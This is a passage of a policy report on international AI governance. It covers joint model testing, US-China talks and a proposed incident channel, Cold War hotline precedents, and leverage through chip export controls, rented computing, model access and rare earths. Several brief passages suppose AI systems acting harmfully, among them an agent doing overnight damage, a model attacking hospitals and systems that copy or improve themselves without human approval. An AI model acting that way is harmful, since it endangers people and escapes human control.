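Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks. Governments can publish everything else, publish a summary, or share the results only with each other. They should choose before the test, because a government that has already seen an embarrassing result will be tempted to keep it secret.

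### Consent, politics and the duty to act

Joint testing of unreleased models depends mostly on developers' goodwill. The American testing scheme is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and it may limit what developers can show foreign governments. The EU is the main exception within the Network, since its AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models. Other members cannot use that power, and confidentiality rules may limit what the Office can tell them.

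In September 2026 several leading companies called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and never accept payment that depends on what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions that letting evaluators in does not guarantee useful results. Government institutes are less exposed to commercial pressure, but a company that can end their access still has some influence over them.

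Institutes can also lose political support at home. A week after the Network's launch, Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that there were concerns about the American institute's future and that Britain appeared to be retreating from requiring developers to submit models for testing. The American institute survived under a new name but did not take part in the next two joint exercises. Technical cooperation continued less visibly. The third exercise used American software for one of its hacking tests, and the American and British bodies have since written a paper together on how to analyse test logs. It therefore helps officials to look at who runs the tests as well as who attends the meetings.

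Even a perfect joint test does not oblige anyone to act. The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and no member has promised the others that it will delay a model that reaches a certain score. A test that a developer has agreed to is also different from an inspection to enforce an agreement, where the party being inspected may have something to hide. If two governments want a shared test to affect a release, they have to agree beforehand what score would worry them and who would then call the developer.

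## Setting up talks and an incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun their own talks outside the Network. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, through which each government would promptly warn the other of a serious event involving AI. They have published very little about how it will work.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They did not agree on a joint statement or a joint project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the summaries that the two governments published. Both sides called the talks constructive. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the UN at the centre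 of AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

The American and Chinese delegations were poorly matched. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and brought specialists in AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with the technical ministries in support. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames this mismatch for the discussion straying into politics and trade.

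Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not cover frontier models. It is useful because both leaders endorsed the same commitment, which either government can quote to the other.

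The governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. After Donald Trump returned to office, they talked mostly about chips. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, interest in safety talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed it in television interviews. Trump said he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent promised a protocol on terrorist access to AI.

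### The agreement in Washington

The United States and China held the first session in September as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the session, the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

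Xi visited Washington a few days later, on 23–25 September. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so "SI incident" suggests a rarer event than the White House probably means.

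China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a different account, saying the leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI "dialogue mechanisms" and to work together to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That report does not mention the incident channel. It also uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence", although the White House said both countries had agreed to the new term.

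Washington talks about the channel more than Beijing does, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it, together with faster work on military crisis communications. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

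### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean this meeting, and if so, the governments kept to their schedule. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting lasted about an hour. The leaders also had to cover tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan, so they can hardly have compared testing methods. Neither the Chinese summary nor the remarks that Trump and Bessent made afterwards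 describe a separate session for officials or technical experts, so it is unclear whether one took place in November.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase therefore has no agreed public meaning, and it does not specify a risk, a model or anything a developer must do.

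Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is also unclear whether this was the guardrail Trump had in mind, and the understanding would not address an accident at a private developer.

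The Chinese summary of the meeting, carried in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. Its passage on AI contains only Xi's appeal for coordination and human control, and the article does not mention guardrails, military AI, or the incident channel. An American official could not quote this text to hold China to Bessent's version, as he could with the 2024 nuclear statement.

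Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint sentence on military AI, or a named office to run the channel, would be better evidence of progress than another positive description of the talks.

### Two precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. They signed a memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line that August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Writing gave each side time to translate and think, and it left a record. Operators tested the line every hour.

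The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged some 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

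The hotline between Washington and Moscow could not guarantee honest answers. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter called obviously false.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They had used their hotline for eight years before they agreed on which incidents to report, so governments today do not need a perfect definition of an AI incident before they open a line.

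Communication between the United States and China in a crisis has been much less reliable. In April 2001 a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, but for hours senior Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

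These lines have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. But the refusal in 2023 was a political decision that better equipment would not have changed. Chinese officers have often suspected that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. They may also need permission from the party leadership before they can say anything useful.

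An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if Beijing refuses to answer to show its anger, or if the person who picks up has no authority to speak.

### Choices in building the channel

The governments have not publicly settled most of the practical details. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In his November speech, Bessent added only that the incidents would be "serious".

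| Choice | Main options | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Trade officials, diplomats, security officials or technical agencies | Trade officials have led the talks, but no operator for the channel |
| What counts as an incident | Only threats to national security, or also unexpected model behaviour and large failures | A US proposal for the narrower option, but no agreed definition |
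| Who answers at night | Named contacts, a permanent duty desk or the leaders' offices | Nothing |
| What to disclose | A bare warning, technical signs of the problem or details of the model | Nothing |
| What follows an alert | An acknowledgement, a call between experts or a period of restraint | Nothing |

Trade officials meet often and have their leaders' trust. Bessent could take a proposal from the trade talks to Trump within days. But a finance minister's staff cannot judge whether a model has escaped, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their contact with the other side. Neither country can solve this just by sending engineers. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Companies and universities know most about frontier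 AI, while governments have the power to handle a national crisis.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders, and advise the United States to send someone of equal rank along with its experts. The same pairing would suit the incident channel, where a senior official on each side could protect it politically while each country's cyber emergency centre ran it day to day.

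Defining an incident is harder. Under the American proposal, the July break-in at Hugging Face might not have required an alert, because the victim was a private company and the damage was limited. Xiao suggests covering unexpected behaviour by frontier models, major cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities. That list would have included the break-in. Xiao adds that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the attack, so China had something to contribute as well as to learn.

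A broad definition of an incident would produce more alerts, and governments would dislike reporting their own companies' embarrassing mistakes to a rival. A narrow one might leave the line unused for years, so nobody would have any practice when a serious incident occurred. The governments could reduce this problem with two levels, an urgent alert for events that may cause serious harm abroad and a routine notice for the rest. They should also copy the word "unexplained" from the 1971 agreement, because in the first hours nobody may know whether a model, a criminal or a foreign army is behind an attack.

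A criminal in a third country can download an open-weight Chinese model and use it to attack American companies. Bessent has already complained about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Both governments might be unaware of such an attack beforehand, and the developer could not switch the model off. A useful channel would therefore let governments ask each other questions as well as send warnings.

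Time zones make staffing important. In winter, 3 p.m. in Washington is 4 a.m. in Beijing, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage before the office opens. Xiao recommends starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a more formal system. Naming contacts is cheap and quick, but they are not much use if they are asleep or have to wait for permission to reply. Each contact needs a deputy, and both need advance authority to acknowledge an alert and bring in a specialist. Regular test calls at inconvenient hours would show whether the arrangement works.

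What to disclose depends on what the recipient has to do. To stop an attack, a hospital needs to know which systems are at risk and what the attack looks like, but it does not need the model's weights. Even this information can be sensitive, because a recipient who gets a description of the software flaw that a model exploits also learns how to exploit it. The governments could agree in advance on a short standard message that covers what happened, when it started, whether it is still going on and how to recognize it.

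A government also cannot pass on what its own companies have not reported. Under the voluntary federal scheme in the United States, the government could learn of an accident late, and even a reliable channel to Beijing would not prevent that delay. Officials who want fast international alerts may first have to get companies to report accidents quickly to their own government.

A government that receives an alert can at least confirm that it has understood. A call between specialists would be more useful. A promise not to retaliate until both sides had examined the evidence would go further, but a state that had attacked on purpose could abuse it by claiming an accident. Deadlines for acknowledging an alert and for putting experts on the line therefore look more achievable. Neither government has publicly committed to such deadlines, or to stopping a model when the other raises the alarm.

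### Do the talks make either country safer?

The best argument for the channel is that it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Xiao warns that a false alarm or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system could lead a distrustful government to retaliate before it understood what had happened. Bessent also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The USS *Liberty* case suggests a timely message can help even when the two sides distrust each other, partly because the Soviets could check Johnson's explanation against what the aircraft then did. An AI alert will likewise be more convincing if it includes something the recipient can check.

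*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Officials who have met several times will know whom to call and how the other side usually describes a problem, and they cannot learn this during an emergency.

Supporters also hope that talks will reveal risks that one side has missed. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts regularly compare how they test models and reduce dangers, starting with hacking, weapons and unreliable behaviour in critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, in which each country would adopt a safeguard because it considered it useful, without waiting for a concession.

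Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official who doubts China's commitments, hopes for an agreement that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that both goals were too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the incident channel, part of what Triolo wanted, but they have not announced any red lines.

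The first objection is that talks could give Beijing valuable information. If American officials explain how they test models, their Chinese counterparts will also learn what those tests might miss. American developers take this danger seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude such access from the talks. If American officials did that and also withheld their test questions, they could still compare procedures with China at fairly low risk. They would also learn something about China's safeguards, which outsiders find hard to judge.

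Some people also fear that China will use talks to slow the United States while China catches up. There is little sign of this so far, because nothing the governments have announced delays any model. China, in turn, worries that Washington will use safety to hold back Chinese open-weight models, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to try. A more realistic danger is that both governments treat meetings as a substitute for action. They took more than two years to hold a second dialogue, and when their leaders met in November, they still had not publicly explained the channel they had agreed to in September.

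Either government is more likely to use the talks as leverage because they began as part of trade negotiations. China could offer to keep the channel open in return for better access to chips, or the United States could threaten to close it during a tariff dispute. Xiao advises both governments to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This would probably improve the mood of the talks, but it would also give China a reason to schedule them whenever it expected a restriction. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the safety dialogue should not cover those controls.

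In the one small test so far, the leaders still discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit after the United States had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. That is mildly reassuring, although attending a planned summit is easier than answering an unexpected call during a dispute. A written promise to staff the channel even when other talks have broken down would protect it better, as would moving its daily operation out of the trade ministries.

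Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser in the Trump administration, supports dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A channel for warnings would not create a regulator or limit developers, so it should be compatible with his position. If the governments later added red lines or shared release rules, they would have to address his objection.

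### What unofficial experts can do

Scientists and former officials from the two countries also meet without their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction. No government has to follow these proposals, but they show that experts on both sides can agree on fairly specific wording.

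Participants in unofficial talks do not speak for their governments, so they can discuss ideas that officials would hesitate to raise and keep meeting when official talks lapse. Xiao reports that expert groups already discuss many of the technical subjects on the proposed official agenda, and sees politics as the main obstacle. The Chinese government has not published specific aims for the dialogue, which has let the United States shape much of the agenda. Chinese experts could help fill that gap with proposals that their government can adopt or disown.

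These meetings are becoming harder to hold. Xiao warns that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet and may fear trouble with travel or regulators if they take part. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries. Supporting such meetings is a practical and inexpensive way for a middle power to help. But they cannot produce a binding promise, and an official should find out whether anyone in government reads their conclusions.

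The experts could usefully rehearse an incident. They could invent a case in which an American model attacks Chinese hospitals at night, draft the first alert, and ask serving officials on both sides who would receive it. If nobody could name that person, the governments would know to fix that before announcing that the channel was open.

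## Measuring leverage from chips, computing, models and minerals

A government that cannot persuade another in talks may turn to leverage, the ability to change another state's policy by granting, withholding or threatening something that state values. For frontier AI, that could be advanced chips and the machines that make them, rented computing power, access to the best models, or the minerals in the hardware. Governments mostly use this leverage through export controls, which require companies to get permission before they supply goods, software or services to foreign users. Tariffs and access to consumer markets can also create leverage, but they depend on what a country buys rather than what it sells.

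Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) named this kind of power in their article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. The United States has done both with SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

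The main hubs of the AI supply chain are in different countries. Nvidia is in the United States, TSMC is in Taiwan, and the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. The United States therefore needs other governments to cooperate, willingly or under pressure, to cut China off from the supply chain completely.

### Five questions about a lever

A large market share is a poor measure of leverage on its own. An official can get a better idea by asking five questions:

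- How much does the target depend on the good, and do the losses reach the people who make its policy?
- How soon can the target find or build a replacement?
- What does using the lever cost its owner?
- How can the target retaliate?
- Is the demand clear enough to meet, and will the pressure stop if the target meets it?

A rough formula shows how the answers fit together. Let L be the target's loss for each month without the good, and T the number of months it needs to replace it. Let p be the chance that the owner cuts off supply if the target refuses the demand, r the chance that the owner does so even if the target agrees, and C what agreeing would cost the target. A target that cares only about these things should agree if:

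C < (p − r) × L × T

Suppose a country would lose $1 billion a month for 24 months, or $24 billion in all. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the country should accept any demand that costs it less than $16.8 billion. If r is 0.7, the limit falls to $2.4 billion, although the country depends on the good just as much.

The owner's costs and the target's ability to retaliate both lower p by making the threat less believable. A vague demand raises r, because the target can't be sure anything it does will be enough. In real cases most of these numbers are guesses, and C has to include the embarrassment of giving in to a rival. The formula is still useful because arguments about chips tend to focus on L and T, and r can matter just as much.

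### How often economic pressure works

Researchers disagree widely about how often economic sanctions succeed. The best-known count comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and classed 40 (35%) as successes.

Robert Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only five as successes, a rate of about 4% across the full dataset. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, found that the target had not conceded in eight, classed six as trade disputes rather than sanctions as he defined them, and judged three unclear. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions credit for contributing to a partial success, while Pape required a concession that nothing else explained better.

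The size of the demand also matters. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues counted 70 successes in 204 cases, about the same rate as before. But sanctions succeeded in 22 of 43 cases (51%) when the aim was a modest policy change, compared with 10 of 33 (30%) for other major changes, a category that excludes military aims and regime change. Sanctions also worked better against friends than against enemies. On that evidence, pressure might get an ally to require incident reports from its developers, but would be much less likely to get a rival to stop a training run.

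Both counts probably miss some successes. Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that targets willing to give in often do so when threatened, before sanctions are imposed. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore disproportionately include targets that resist.

### Chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese developers have responded by buying weaker chips, using domestic ones, and renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Some may also have used smuggled chips. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a US official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

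According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that rents out "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide significant computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

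The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, fewer than Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing for experiments or to serve some customers, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model. Data centres that work together as a single system share one limit, so a company could not get around it by splitting a training run between them.

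Because chips might be diverted, the rule also requires licences for those going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify their end users. Washington may therefore learn who is renting computing power, as well as being able to cut them off. Farrell and Newman described these two powers over a hub.

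Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from anonymous sources and was made a week after the rule took effect, so it is better evidence of Moonshot's dependence on overseas computing than of an actual delay. If the forecast is right, cutting off that access could slow a leading Chinese developer considerably but not stop it.

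The costs to the United States and its partners are already visible. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20% to around 5%, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and earlier restrictions left the company with about $2.5 billion of chips it could not deliver. The new rule also hurts Asian data centres. The Business Times reported that some were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October.

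Fear of China's reaction can also make Washington slower to act. ABC News reported accusations that the Commerce Department acted late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In the formula, the possibility of retaliation had lowered p.

Washington has also tried loosening its controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications. By May they had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, potentially some 750,000 in total. The United States wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through American territory for testing. According to Fudan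 University, Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. Trump said China preferred to develop its own chips, while the Fudan article attributes the lack of deliveries to the American conditions, which raised fears of tampering and backdoors. Either way, Beijing did not treat access to the H200 as worth a large concession.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose of the November rule as stopping buyers from getting around existing controls and protecting national security. Foreign safety laws are not among the government's stated reasons. The document also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so it could have offered Beijing easier access to computing in return for a safety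 commitment, though there is no public sign that it did.

### Access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, as Conner recounts in his article on American licensing. Foreign users had no access to them for 19 days, regardless of their governments' relations with Washington.

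The episode showed that the United States can cut off a model much faster than it can cut off chips. A country keeps the chips it has already bought, but a closed model runs on computers the developer controls, so access can end overnight. A model is also quicker to replace than chips. Most customers could switch to OpenAI or Google within days, and would face serious problems only if Washington restricted those companies too. Open-weight models offer a way out of American control, but they are some months behind in cyber capabilities, which matters most to governments and banks that want to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

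The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the withdrawal and debated "trusted access", which would let chosen foreign governments and companies use the most capable American models. The United States might be able to reward allies this way without giving up much. It could offer them early access on conditions, such as rules on securing the model, and withdraw the offer from a country that broke them. But the allies had just seen the United States interrupt access without any dispute with them, and an ally that expects to lose the model even if it complies has little reason to change its law to keep it.

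The June order was directed at an American company, and nothing public suggests that it was meant to get any foreign government to pass a law. Its legal basis is also an uncertain model for future orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created a specific control on exporting the weights of certain closed models, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The government can presumably still use its general export powers, but foreign customers have no published threshold for when it might do so.

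Developers control part of this leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic try to stop rivals from distilling their models, which means training another model on their answers. The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but delayed it. One source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new computing rule could push the launch into 2027. A government that wanted to offer relief from the distillation safeguards would first have to persuade the companies.

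### Rare earths

China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes a similar share of the magnets. Chipmaking machines and data centres need some of these products, but the car and arms industries need far more. China can therefore put pressure on Washington over AI by restricting supplies to those industries, without threatening America's AI companies.

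In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within about two months, some carmakers had to stop production lines. In October, China announced much broader controls that would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Licence applications involving advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, would have required case-by-case review.

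Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response. Three weeks after the Chinese announcement, he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States lowered some tariffs. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

This is the clearest recent case of a supply lever changing another state's technology policy. China's lever scored well on most of the five questions. American factories felt the losses within weeks and could not replace the magnets quickly, and Washington could satisfy Beijing by suspending a particular rule. China could also keep its side of the deal by issuing licences again. American tariffs contributed to the result too, so it is hard to say how much the minerals achieved alone. China also used the minerals to weaken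 an export control and made no demand about AI safety.

According to Seth, Bessent warned in June 2026 that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". The United States uses its own chip controls in much the same way, so neither side can easily call such pressure illegitimate.

### China's controls on its own AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could export the restricted technologies with permission.

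The draft would give Beijing little leverage at first. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign hospital could therefore keep a Chinese model it had downloaded, or continue using the developer's app. Beijing would gain much more leverage if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to those models. But these companies win customers abroad through openness and low prices, so China would lose business by restricting access.

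The draft's stated aims are closer to frontier safety than those of any other control described here. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But the draft restricts exports from China and does not ask other governments to adopt any rule. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not directed at any specific country. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final list takes effect.

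### Pooling the levers

A supplier has more leverage if the target cannot buy from someone else. On 15 November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports listed only nine signatories, omitting Singapore.

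The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and agreed to work together to protect them from theft, hostile control and economic coercion. They proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The declaration calls for each country to enforce its own policies more strongly, but does not commit them to impose the same export controls. The original signatories did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which control two of the most important hubs in the chip industry.

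*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration itself does not impose a blockade, but Chinese buyers would have fewer suppliers if its members matched one another's controls. None of its reported provisions requires anyone to regulate frontier models.

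### Why denial is hard to turn into regulation

Almost all of these measures aimed to slow a rival's AI, protect a country's own technology, or weaken someone else's trade restrictions. An official who wants to use them to obtain safety rules will have few precedents, and American chip controls illustrate why. Washington restricts chips to stay ahead of China, and it would want to stay ahead whether or not China tested its models well. A Chinese leader deciding on a new safety law would therefore expect the restrictions to continue in either case. In the formula, p and r are both close to 1, so the difference between them is close to zero and even a very painful control provides almost no reason to agree.

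To bargain with the controls, the United States would have to promise to relax them in return for a specific step by China, and then do so. That would be difficult at home, because many members of Congress want tighter controls regardless of China's safety policy. Relaxing the controls could also backfire, since more computing power would help China build more dangerous models sooner. Renting out computing power causes fewer of these problems than selling chips, because the provider can end a rental if the customer's government breaks its word, while chips already in China are hard to take back.

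Controls can still contribute to safety even if they don't lead another country to pass a law. If they keep the number of frontier developers small, fewer companies can cause a disaster, and a government with a comfortable lead may accept delays for testing. But controls may also push the restricted country to cut corners to catch up, and they make its government less likely to believe that safety proposals are sincere. These effects are much harder to measure than a delayed release.

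A narrow demand on a friendly country is more likely to succeed. The United States could, for example, grant chip licences for a Gulf state only if the recipient guards model weights properly. The recipient would know what to do, both sides could check whether it had done it, and Washington would have no other strategic reason to withhold the chips. The 51% success rate for modest aims is more relevant to such a case than the controls on China.

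### Does using a lever speed up its replacement?

The main objection to all these controls is that each use encourages the target to find another supplier. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several kinds of them. Beijing's lukewarm response to the H200 suggests it now values independence more than some extra computing power. Developers have also adapted. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times as large.

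In two older cases, buyers also became less dependent on a foreign supplier. China reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan got about 90% of its supply from China. Japan invested in an Australian producer, among other measures, and reduced that share to around 60% over the following decade. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean companies found other sources for one of them, hydrogen fluoride, and their imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020.

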